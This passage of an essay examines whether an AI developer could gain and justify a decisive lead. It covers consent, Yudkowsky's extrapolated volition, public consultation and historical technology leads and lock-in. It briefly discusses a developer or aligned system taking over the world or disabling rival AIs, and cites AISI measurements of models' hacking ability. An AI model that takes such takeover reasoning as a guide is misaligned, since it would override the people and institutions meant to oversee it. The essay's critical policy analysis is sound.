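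A commenter in the aggression debate replied that nobody has ever got a technology right at the first attempt, and that developers find the blind spot and fix it in the next version. Most products improve this way, and the reply is strong as long as the people harmed by a mistake can report it and somebody has the power and motive to correct it. It fails if the first version prevents later ones, or if those in charge don't agree that the reported problem is a fault.

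A developer might accept all this and still say that if it stands aside, someone less careful will act instead. That may be a reason to stay in the race, but it is a poor reason for the winner to settle everything afterward. A developer that feared a reckless rival could stop the dangerous project and leave all other decisions to other people. For example, the poster imagined an aligned system that would disable any dangerous AI that appeared and do nothing else. Even so, if a company announces that it must take over the world to save it, many people will suspect that it invented the danger as an excuse. The poster thought this suspicion could discredit true warnings about AI.

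### Binding people who are not yet born

Future people can't consent to anything, and every generation makes choices that affect them. Thomas Jefferson thought this was a problem for ordinary laws. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that one generation's debts may pay for things that benefit the next, and that government would be unstable if its laws kept expiring.

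Madison made the stronger practical argument, but he could assume that later Americans would be able to repeal what they disliked. If a developer could lock in its values, later generations would not have that ability. Refusing to build AGI can also bind later people, though in most cases they could reverse the decision and build it. The objection on behalf of future generations is therefore strongest against irreversible choices and fairly weak against reversible ones.

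### Proposals for declining to choose

A developer that took these objections seriously might try to win without choosing the outcome. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of working out what humanity would want under better conditions. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B.

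The system would do the same for all of humanity on every important question. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far an estimate can be trusted:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
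- *Muddle* is how far they contradict themselves.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he or she is now.

Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people shared them, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would leave options open where humanity's future depended on decisions that people had not yet made. If the estimates became too chaotic, an early version of the system would shut down, suspend itself or call a programmer rather than guess.

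This proposal represents everyone, but it does much less to secure their consent, because the system relies on a prediction of each person and never has to ask them. Yudkowsky saw the danger of humans claiming this kind of authority, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought an AI called for different precautions, but a citizen would still find it hard to challenge a decision justified by what a wiser version of that citizen would have said.

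People may also never agree, however much they learn. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the proposal's main problems, and reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends it only to someone who is extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated goals.

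The long reflection, which Toby Ord and MacAskill have promoted, would leave the thinking to real people. Participants could openly object and change their minds, which the predicted people in Yudkowsky's proposal could not do. But the reflection would also need the strong authority that worried Hanson.

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. He rejects utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, because past utopias from Plato's onwards now look dystopian. He also thinks solving the most urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to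 decide which to tackle first.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also wants a wide range of futures to remain possible, better arguments to win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Most people would want the first four whatever else they valued, but the other three are more contentious. Someone who believes that scripture has already settled how to live may not want every future kept open. Stability also conflicts with openness, because arrangements that are hard to overturn are also hard to correct. Forethought leaves the details to later essays. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

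Kokotajlo makes a more conventional proposal, which is to let everyone vote on the values of a few powerful systems. He focuses on a few systems because he thinks that is more realistic than millions of people each owning a small one. He hopes the vote would guarantee certain rights to all humans and give everyone a share of the profits. Unlike a prediction of what people would want, a vote lets them speak for themselves. But it would also let majorities mistreat minorities unless something protected the rights he has in mind.

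### Asking the public

AI companies have tried public consultation on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software found two groups with different opinions, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. They then removed duplicates and reworded the rest so that Anthropic could use them in training.

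The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic had already written for its chatbot. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics and had similar political leanings.

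In a more international exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it intends the models to behave. Most of the answers agreed with the document. OpenAI revised some of the passages where answers differed, and decided for itself which suggestions to adopt.

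These exercises produced real changes, and the two opinion groups in Anthropic's study agreed on more than some might have expected. But the participants advised only on how a chatbot should behave. Nobody asked them whether the company should build superintelligence or who should control it. The companies also wrote the questions and could ignore the answers, so the public could express its views but could not hold anyone to account.

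### Whether choosing the procedure sets the future

Even with a binding vote, somebody would still have to choose the voting rule. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether an AI system should refuse all requests for help with dangerous research, help only licensed researchers, or help anyone.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuse | License | Help anyone |
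| 35 | Help anyone | License | Refuse |
| 25 | License | Help anyone | Refuse |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the system refuses everyone. In a run-off between the top two, the 25 people who preferred licensing switch to helping anyone, and that option wins 60 to 40. If each option is compared with each of the others, licensing wins, beating refusal 60 to 40 and helping anyone 65 to 35. The same opinions produce three different results, so a developer that knew the opinions could get whichever result it wanted by choosing the rule.

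The more elaborate proposals involve more choices of this kind. Yudkowsky's designer has to decide whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them, and how to weigh strong wishes against common ones. In Arbital's summary, only the wishes of humans who exist now count, so later generations and animals matter only as far as those humans would care about them. Yudkowsky answers that the system could rewrite its own method if people's extrapolated wishes called for it. However, the first version would still determine how the system estimated those wishes.

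Choosing a procedure does set the future to some extent, but it isn't necessarily as bad as choosing the outcome. The framers of the US Constitution, for example, influenced what came later but could not dictate it. They gave disproportionate power to slaveholding states, and even barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. But they also provided a way to amend almost everything else, and later Americans used it to abolish slavery, though that took a civil war, and to give women the vote.

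A developer's choice of procedure would be easier to defend if other people had agreed to it, if the developer could not predict whom it would favour, and if those living under it could change it. These conditions are easier to meet early. A company that still needs investors, chips and official permission has to consider other people's terms. Once it has a decisive lead, it can probably predict which procedure would suit it, and others may be unable to insist on a different one.

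## How long technical leads last and when they grow

Whether a developer gains a decisive lead depends on whether its early lead shrinks or grows. If rivals catch up within a year or two, the developer has only that long to set standards or use its strength before it becomes one of several. If being ahead helps it advance faster than its rivals, even a small lead could eventually leave them unable to compete. Most past leads have faded. People who expect a lasting lead in AI usually accept this, but argue that AI is different because earlier technologies could do little to improve themselves.

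### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted about four years and six weeks. Many American officials had expected longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as much as twenty years. A Central Intelligence Agency memorandum written three weeks after the Soviet test still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet test.

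Spying shortened the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help. By that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly to six or seven years.

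The monopoly was also much weaker than it looked. According to figures that the historian David Alan Rosenberg published in 1982, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and in 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought Soviet troops could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe.

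Soviet leaders were not easily intimidated. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Moscow's support, and in June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and he relied on an airlift to supply the city. He was reluctant to use the bomb again, and told advisers that summer that it was not a military weapon because it killed women and children. Others, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought Washington should threaten Moscow with war while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. Truman's government proposed international control of atomic energy instead, and by the time it had a large stockpile, the monopoly was nearly over.

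The United States kept its lead in numbers for much longer. In 1962 it had around 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union had about 3,300. This lead of almost eight to one did not let the United States dictate terms. Even a few warheads landing on American cities would have been a catastrophe, so President Kennedy went to great lengths to avoid war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

This is one case, and another leader might not have chosen restraint as Truman did. Also, unlike AI, a stockpile of bombs did very little to help its owner design better ones or grow its economy, so having the lead did little to help the United States extend it.

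### Pioneers in ordinary markets

Companies that sell a new kind of product first often lose the market to someone else. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies decades before Pampers did. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 per cent of pioneers had failed, that the average pioneer's market share was 10 per cent, and that pioneers led only 11 per cent of the categories. Surveys in the 1980s had suggested that pioneers typically held about 30 per cent of their markets. But those surveys questioned companies that were still in business, which left out the pioneers that had failed and let successful latecomers describe themselves as pioneers.

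Golder and Tellis also looked at the companies that led each market while it was first growing quickly. These had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8 per cent of them later failed. That comparison unfairly favours latecomers because it includes only those that had already succeeded, not the many that failed to. William Robinson and Sungwook Min made a fairer comparison in 2002 by following 167 pioneers and 267 early followers in industrial goods. About two-thirds of the pioneers survived for ten years, compared with about half of the followers. Being first seems to help a company survive, but it is far from a guarantee of leading the market later.

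Even innovators that stay in business keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to buyers, mainly through lower prices. He estimated that innovators capture about 7 per cent of the value at first, and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20 per cent a year as others imitate them, leaving about a tenth after ten years. In Bresnahan's model, this means the inventor's share, λ, averages about 0.02.

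Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and a developer with few rivals might keep much more. Even at his rate, if AI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, its developers would keep about $220 billion a year. But most of the gains would go to buyers, who may include the leader's rivals, so the leader might not grow rich enough to leave everyone else behind.

### Measured gaps between AI models

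The leading AI companies mostly keep their models closed and sell access to them, while other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is a rough measure of how soon the leading models' abilities become available to everyone.

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best model in the world was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released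 in August 2025. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

Epoch's method favours the followers, because it counts two models as level unless the difference between them is statistically clear. If an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months. Epoch adds that the real gap may be larger because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and because closed companies don't always release their best systems. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

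The leading model has changed often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted about three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures count a company replacing its own top model as a change of leader, so some companies will have stayed ahead for longer than any of their models did.

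Gaps between countries have lasted longer than gaps between models. Epoch AI compared models released as late as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A country can therefore keep its lead even while its companies overtake one another.

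General test scores may not reflect the abilities that matter most in a conflict. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared how well open-weight models and older closed ones can hack. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network. Breaking into it fully takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

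A long attempt on the simulated network was also cheaper with the follower, GLM-5.2, at an estimated $46 compared with about $85 for the older closed models. But the closed model's developer had had those months in which nobody could download anything as good.

Newer tests are less favourable to the followers. AISI warned that two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that open models might not match them as quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide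 margin*. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that the best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking. The gap may have widened since July, but Epoch and AISI use different tests.

All these lags measure how long followers took to reach past frontiers, and nobody yet knows how long they will take to reach the current one. Still, followers have stayed within a year of the frontier by nearly every measure here. A seven-month lead would matter as much as the thirty-year lead in Kokotajlo's argument only if progress ran about fifty times as fast as it has since the Industrial Revolution.

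### When a lead feeds itself

A new kind of feedback could change this historical pattern. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models when that would happen. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps growing and its rival no longer has any policy that could restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this does not mean that the leader can dominate the world, and it need not involve military power.

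The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in:

- technology (*x*), meaning how capable each economy's AI is
- deployment (*z*), meaning how much of the economy's work AI does
- hardware (*h*), meaning the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's amount divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two economies are equal and about 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which outside advantages such as better research institutions widen the gaps. After that, the gaps change only through their effects on one another.

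If there is plenty of hardware, the technology and deployment gaps change each year by roughly

change in x = βz − fx

change in z = ρx − gz

Here β represents learning from deployment, because systems in wide use produce data and experience that help their developers improve them. ρ represents the effect of technology on deployment, because better systems attract more buyers. The technology gap fades at rate *f* as knowledge spreads and the follower imitates the leader. The deployment gap fades at rate *g* as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI too.

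To see when the lead grows, suppose the leader has a technology gap of *x*. The deployment gap widens until fading balances the effect of better technology, which happens when *z* = ρ*x*/*g*. That deployment gap then adds βρ*x*/*g* a year to the technology gap, while fading removes *fx*. The lead grows if it gains more than it loses:

βρ > fg

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps fade at 0.2. The lead grows because the product of β and ρ (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) is larger than the product of the fade rates (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). In the "scaling wall" example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps fade at 0.25. The lead shrinks because 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is smaller than 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

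If the leader starts with gaps of 0.05 in both technology and deployment, and investment moves quickly to wherever productivity is higher, its income starts about 10 per cent above the follower's. After five years, the flywheel would make the leader about 27 times as rich as the follower if hardware were plentiful, whereas at the scaling wall its advantage would fall to about 4 per cent. No real economy could keep up the flywheel's pace for long. The model's rates stay constant however wide the gap gets, and Sytsma notes that if a wide gap made catching up easier, the lead would level off at a very large but finite size.

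#### When hardware runs short

A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, since a company can't run systems for which it has no chips. But the leader can also spend its extra income on more chips, which the poorer follower can't afford. If *k* is the rate at which the hardware gap fades and μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware, a hardware-limited lead grows when

βμ > f(k − μ)

Sytsma's "stable gap" example has β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05, with all three gaps fading at 0.15. If hardware were plentiful, the lead would grow, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is more than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. If hardware were scarce, the lead would shrink, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. It would shrink slowly, with the technology gap eventually taking about thirty years to halve. If the leader doubled its reinvestment to μ = 0.1, the lead would grow even with scarce hardware,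 because 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 is more than 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075.

Sytsma ties μ to the share of national income that goes into extra AI infrastructure, with a range from 0.3 to 10 per cent a year. World spending on cloud computing infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, roughly 0.4 per cent of world output. Spending at the top of Sytsma's range would be on the scale of a wartime mobilisation.

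#### When better AI builds better AI

The most powerful feedback in the model is AI speeding up AI research, which needs neither deployment nor hardware. If the speedup is large enough, the technology gap could widen by itself, making *f* negative. Any negative value makes the lead grow, because no other term in the model is strong enough to stop it. This is the economic version of Bostrom's takeoff, and Sytsma calls it an intelligence explosion even when it is fairly slow.

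### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these strengths. For β and ρ, which Sytsma describes as "entirely without empirical precedent", the model allows any value between 0 and 1. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from such ranges. Investment responds quickly to higher productivity in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

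| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead shrank in about 21 per cent of all the simulations, and the income gap reached a hundredfold in about 51 per cent. With a gap that wide, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual income. To open that gap from equality in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

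In the model, a longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead shrank. Slow investment delayed the result more than it changed the outcome. Whether a lead lasts depends on the feedback, while the size of the initial lead mainly affects how quickly the gap becomes extreme. This fits the history of the atomic bomb, where a four-year lead with little feedback ended in rivalry.

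The 51 per cent depends on the range of rates Sytsma chose, so it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. The rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks on its own ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so the gap was bound to grow in about 62.5 per cent of the simulations. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the simulations in which the gap faded. If Sytsma had capped the range at zero, the headline result would have been about 5 per cent.

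The cap of 0.50 rests on rough guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. For simplicity, Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed. Research on the sources of AI progress gives the first assumption some support. If rivals copied nearly everything, the cap would be close to zero.

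The measured gaps between AI models show little sign of such feedback so far. A rate of 0.50 by itself would make the logarithm of the leader's advantage grow by about 65 per cent a year, whereas the average lag of open models grew only from three months to four. But Sytsma's upper figure assumes that only one side has automated its AI research, and Epoch's comparison covers no such case. The AI models that companies sell are also only part of what counts as technology in the model.

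It is also misleading to call all the growing leads decisive. In about 28 per cent of the simulations, the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher after 20 years. Many neighbouring countries have larger income gaps without one dominating the other. By Angus Maddison's estimates, the American economy was almost three times the size of the Soviet one in 1950, yet the two countries remained rivals for another four decades.

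### Acting early

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", would restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", would use certification rules and limits on government purchases to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. Sytsma tried weak, medium and strong versions of each. The strong versions had these results:

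| Technology gap | Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided | Average delay if not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds itself | Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years |
| Feeds itself | Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years |
| Fades | Full-stack denial | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Fades | Ecosystem containment | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

When the technology gap fades over time, denying chips works because it weakens the links that keep the lead growing, such as learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware. Even the medium version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 per cent of these cases. When the technology gap is self-reinforcing, restricting chips only slows the gains from better AI without removing their source.

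Acting earlier helped most when the technology gap reinforced itself. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began early, and far fewer if it waited. These gaps also opened faster, reaching a hundredfold in about ten years on average. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, and that a follower that waits for proof could lose its chance to respond. The evidence for this is weaker when the technology gap fades. Strong denial then worked about equally well at all the earlier starting points, and only 82 of the 4,000 simulations reached a hundredfold gap in this way.

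It is also unclear how a follower would carry out these policies. A country with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supply of chips only if it or its allies made something that the leader couldn't replace. The model doesn't include the cost of the restrictions or the possibility that the leader would retaliate. A follower that responded early might also mistake a temporary lead for a growing one and start a damaging conflict over an advantage that would soon have disappeared.

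### What the model assumes

The main version of the model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so output always rises in proportion to the amount of AI. In today's economy, by contrast, the tasks that machines can't do limit how much output more machines can add. In an appendix, Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people only imperfectly. A growing lead remains possible, but extra deployment adds less to income while people still do much of the work, so the gap may take longer to open. The model also holds many other things fixed, including how much people save and how strongly deployment improves technology.

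The two economies do not explicitly trade with each other, and Nordhaus's estimate matters most for trade. If buyers receive most of the value of an innovation and many of them live in the follower's country, selling AI abroad would make the follower richer too. A leader could prevent this by refusing to sell, but it would lose revenue and some of what it learns from deployment.

The leader Sytsma describes is also a whole economy, so its success doesn't have to belong to the company that developed the AI. A country could pull steadily ahead while the lead passed back and forth among its companies, as it has among American ones since 2024.

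Finally, the model assumes that alignment succeeds and people keep control of their systems, so every extra system the leader deploys does what its operators want.

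## Whether early design choices outlast their makers

A developer that loses its lead may still influence people who have never heard of it, if they use its design. Economists agree that this happens, but they disagree about how often it leaves people with a worse design than they could have had. If the best design would usually have won anyway, it matters much less who developed the technology first.

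### How a small early lead can decide the outcome

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a market in which designs improve as more people use them. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks whichever design is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose that half of all users prefer design A and half prefer design B, and that each earlier adopter adds 1 to a design's value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the next user sees these values:

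| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| User who prefers A | 10 + a | 8 + b |
| User who prefers B | 8 + a | 10 + b |

At first everyone chooses their favourite. But once A is three adopters ahead, even a user who prefers B gets more from A, because the lead of 3 outweighs the preference of 2. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. (At a lead of exactly two, a user who prefers B is indifferent, and I assume here that such users stick with B.)

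Which design wins depends on the order in which users arrive. Suppose that five of ten users prefer design A and five prefer design B. All ten end up with A if the first three to arrive prefer A, and with B if the first three prefer B. On average, it takes only nine adopters for one design to get three ahead. Each design starts with an even chance, but A's chance of winning rises to two in three if the first user prefers it, and to five in six if the second does too. If a developer signs up three users before its rival has a product, its design is certain to win.

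The winner can also be the worse design. Suppose that each user of B adds 2 to its value instead of 1, but the first three users prefer A. The fourth prefers B but still gets 11 from A and only 10 from B, so A wins. After twenty adopters, A is worth 30 to someone who prefers it, but B would have been worth 48 to the same person if those twenty had chosen it. This can happen even though each user chose the better option available at the time.

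Changing course soon becomes expensive. In the original example, when A leads by three, a subsidy slightly above 1 would persuade a user who prefers B to choose B. When A leads by a hundred, the subsidy has to exceed 98. Governments can sometimes move everyone at once instead. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a Sunday in September 1967, twelve years after 83 per cent of voters had rejected the idea.

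An early lead doesn't last if popularity makes a design less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. If each adopter reduced a design's value by 1, neither design could get more than three adopters ahead, and the two would end up with nearly equal shares.

To keep his model simple, Arthur assumed in an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that nobody owns either design and that users don't try to guess what later users will choose. An owner of the better design could give it away to the first few users and recover the cost later, so real markets should sometimes avoid getting stuck with the worse one. Foresight is a less reliable remedy, because people may choose a design only because they expect it to win.

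### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced its layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Latham Sholes, by David's count the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter, applied for a patent in 1867. His machine's typebars tended to jam when two struck in quick succession. Because they struck the paper from underneath, the typist could not see the print and might type a string of identical letters without noticing. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and made the final changes, which put every letter of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type it quickly.

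At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival machines had no typebars, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the original reason for the layout.

David attributes the layout's survival to touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Because typists could not easily retrain and manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, manufacturers adopted Remington's layout. Remington gained little from this because it had sold its typewriter business in 1886.

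David thought the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", and he cited the keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s as evidence. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the extra speed of Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *The Dvorak Keyboard* says the Navy study retrained only fourteen typists, who needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed. Engineer Guy adds that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, wrote the report. In 1956 Earl Strong ran a test for the US government in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and he advised against switching. But Strong may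 not have been neutral either. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of holding a personal grudge and of publicly opposing new layouts before the test began.

According to Engineer Guy, later researchers have found either no advantage for Dvorak or a gain of about 4 per cent at best. At 4 per cent, a typist who retrained for 100 hours would have to type for another 2,500 hours to make up the time. Most people would be sensible to stay with QWERTY, even if they would have been slightly better off learning Dvorak as children.

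Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future and that some things are durable, but objects to the stronger claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them. Laboratory evidence gives this objection some support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes an experiment, published in 2009, in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. Still, changing a choice in a laboratory game is easier than unlearning a skill that took months to acquire.

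Sholes influenced later typists whichever side is right. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that his layout was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as anyone could have expected in 1873, but that the problem was temporary. Several other layouts would probably serve a modern typist equally well. People still use the arrangement he worked out to keep metal bars from colliding, even when they type with their thumbs on touchscreens.

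### Reactors built for submarines

Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors came to dominate civilian nuclear power largely because the US Navy had chosen light water for submarines. These reactors use ordinary water both as a coolant, which carries away heat, and as a moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

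In the 1950s nobody knew which type of nuclear reactor would produce the cheapest electricity. Cowan cites one set of estimates that ranged from 6.4 to 10.3 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, with light-water designs at 6.4 and 6.8 and a fast breeder reactor at 6.5. The engineer who summarised them warned that even the difference between the highest and lowest might fall within the margin of uncertainty.

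The Navy wanted a compact power source that would work underwater without air, and Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of its reactor programme, backed light-water reactors. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. The main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, used what they had learned to sell civilian power stations, often at a fixed price that left them to pay for any overruns. In 1963 General Electric promised electricity from its Oyster Creek station in New Jersey at 4 mills, 60 per cent below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier.

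Experience made each new light-water plant cheaper, much as in Arthur's model. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and that completing the second cut it by another 4. A rival type that was inherently 10 per cent cheaper would therefore still have looked more expensive than the third light-water plant. Expectations had an even larger effect. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, but the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. European countries followed the American orders, and France gave up its own gas-graphite design.

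Light-water reactors still dominate nuclear power. World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy* counted 438 operable reactors in October 2025. More than 70 per cent used pressurised water and 14 per cent boiling water, the two main light-water types, while 11 per cent used heavy water. Individual reactors also last a long time. According to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, their average age in August 2026 was 33 years, and 46 had started up more than 50 years earlier.

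It is harder to show that this was a mistake. Cowan writes that people consider light water inferior, and in his figures, which run to 1987, heavy-water reactors had the better operating record. But nobody can say how well the other types would have done with the same money and experience. Chance also mattered less than in Arthur's model, because the decisive early user was a navy with a large budget and an unusual need, and American subsidies went only to reactor types tested in the United States.

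The first large American civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of a reactor Rickover had wanted for an aircraft carrier. According to Cowan, he proposed the civilian version as a fallback so that he could keep learning about carrier reactors if the government shelved the ship. He was not trying to decide how cities would get their electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted more research first, but others overruled it.

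### The World Wide Web

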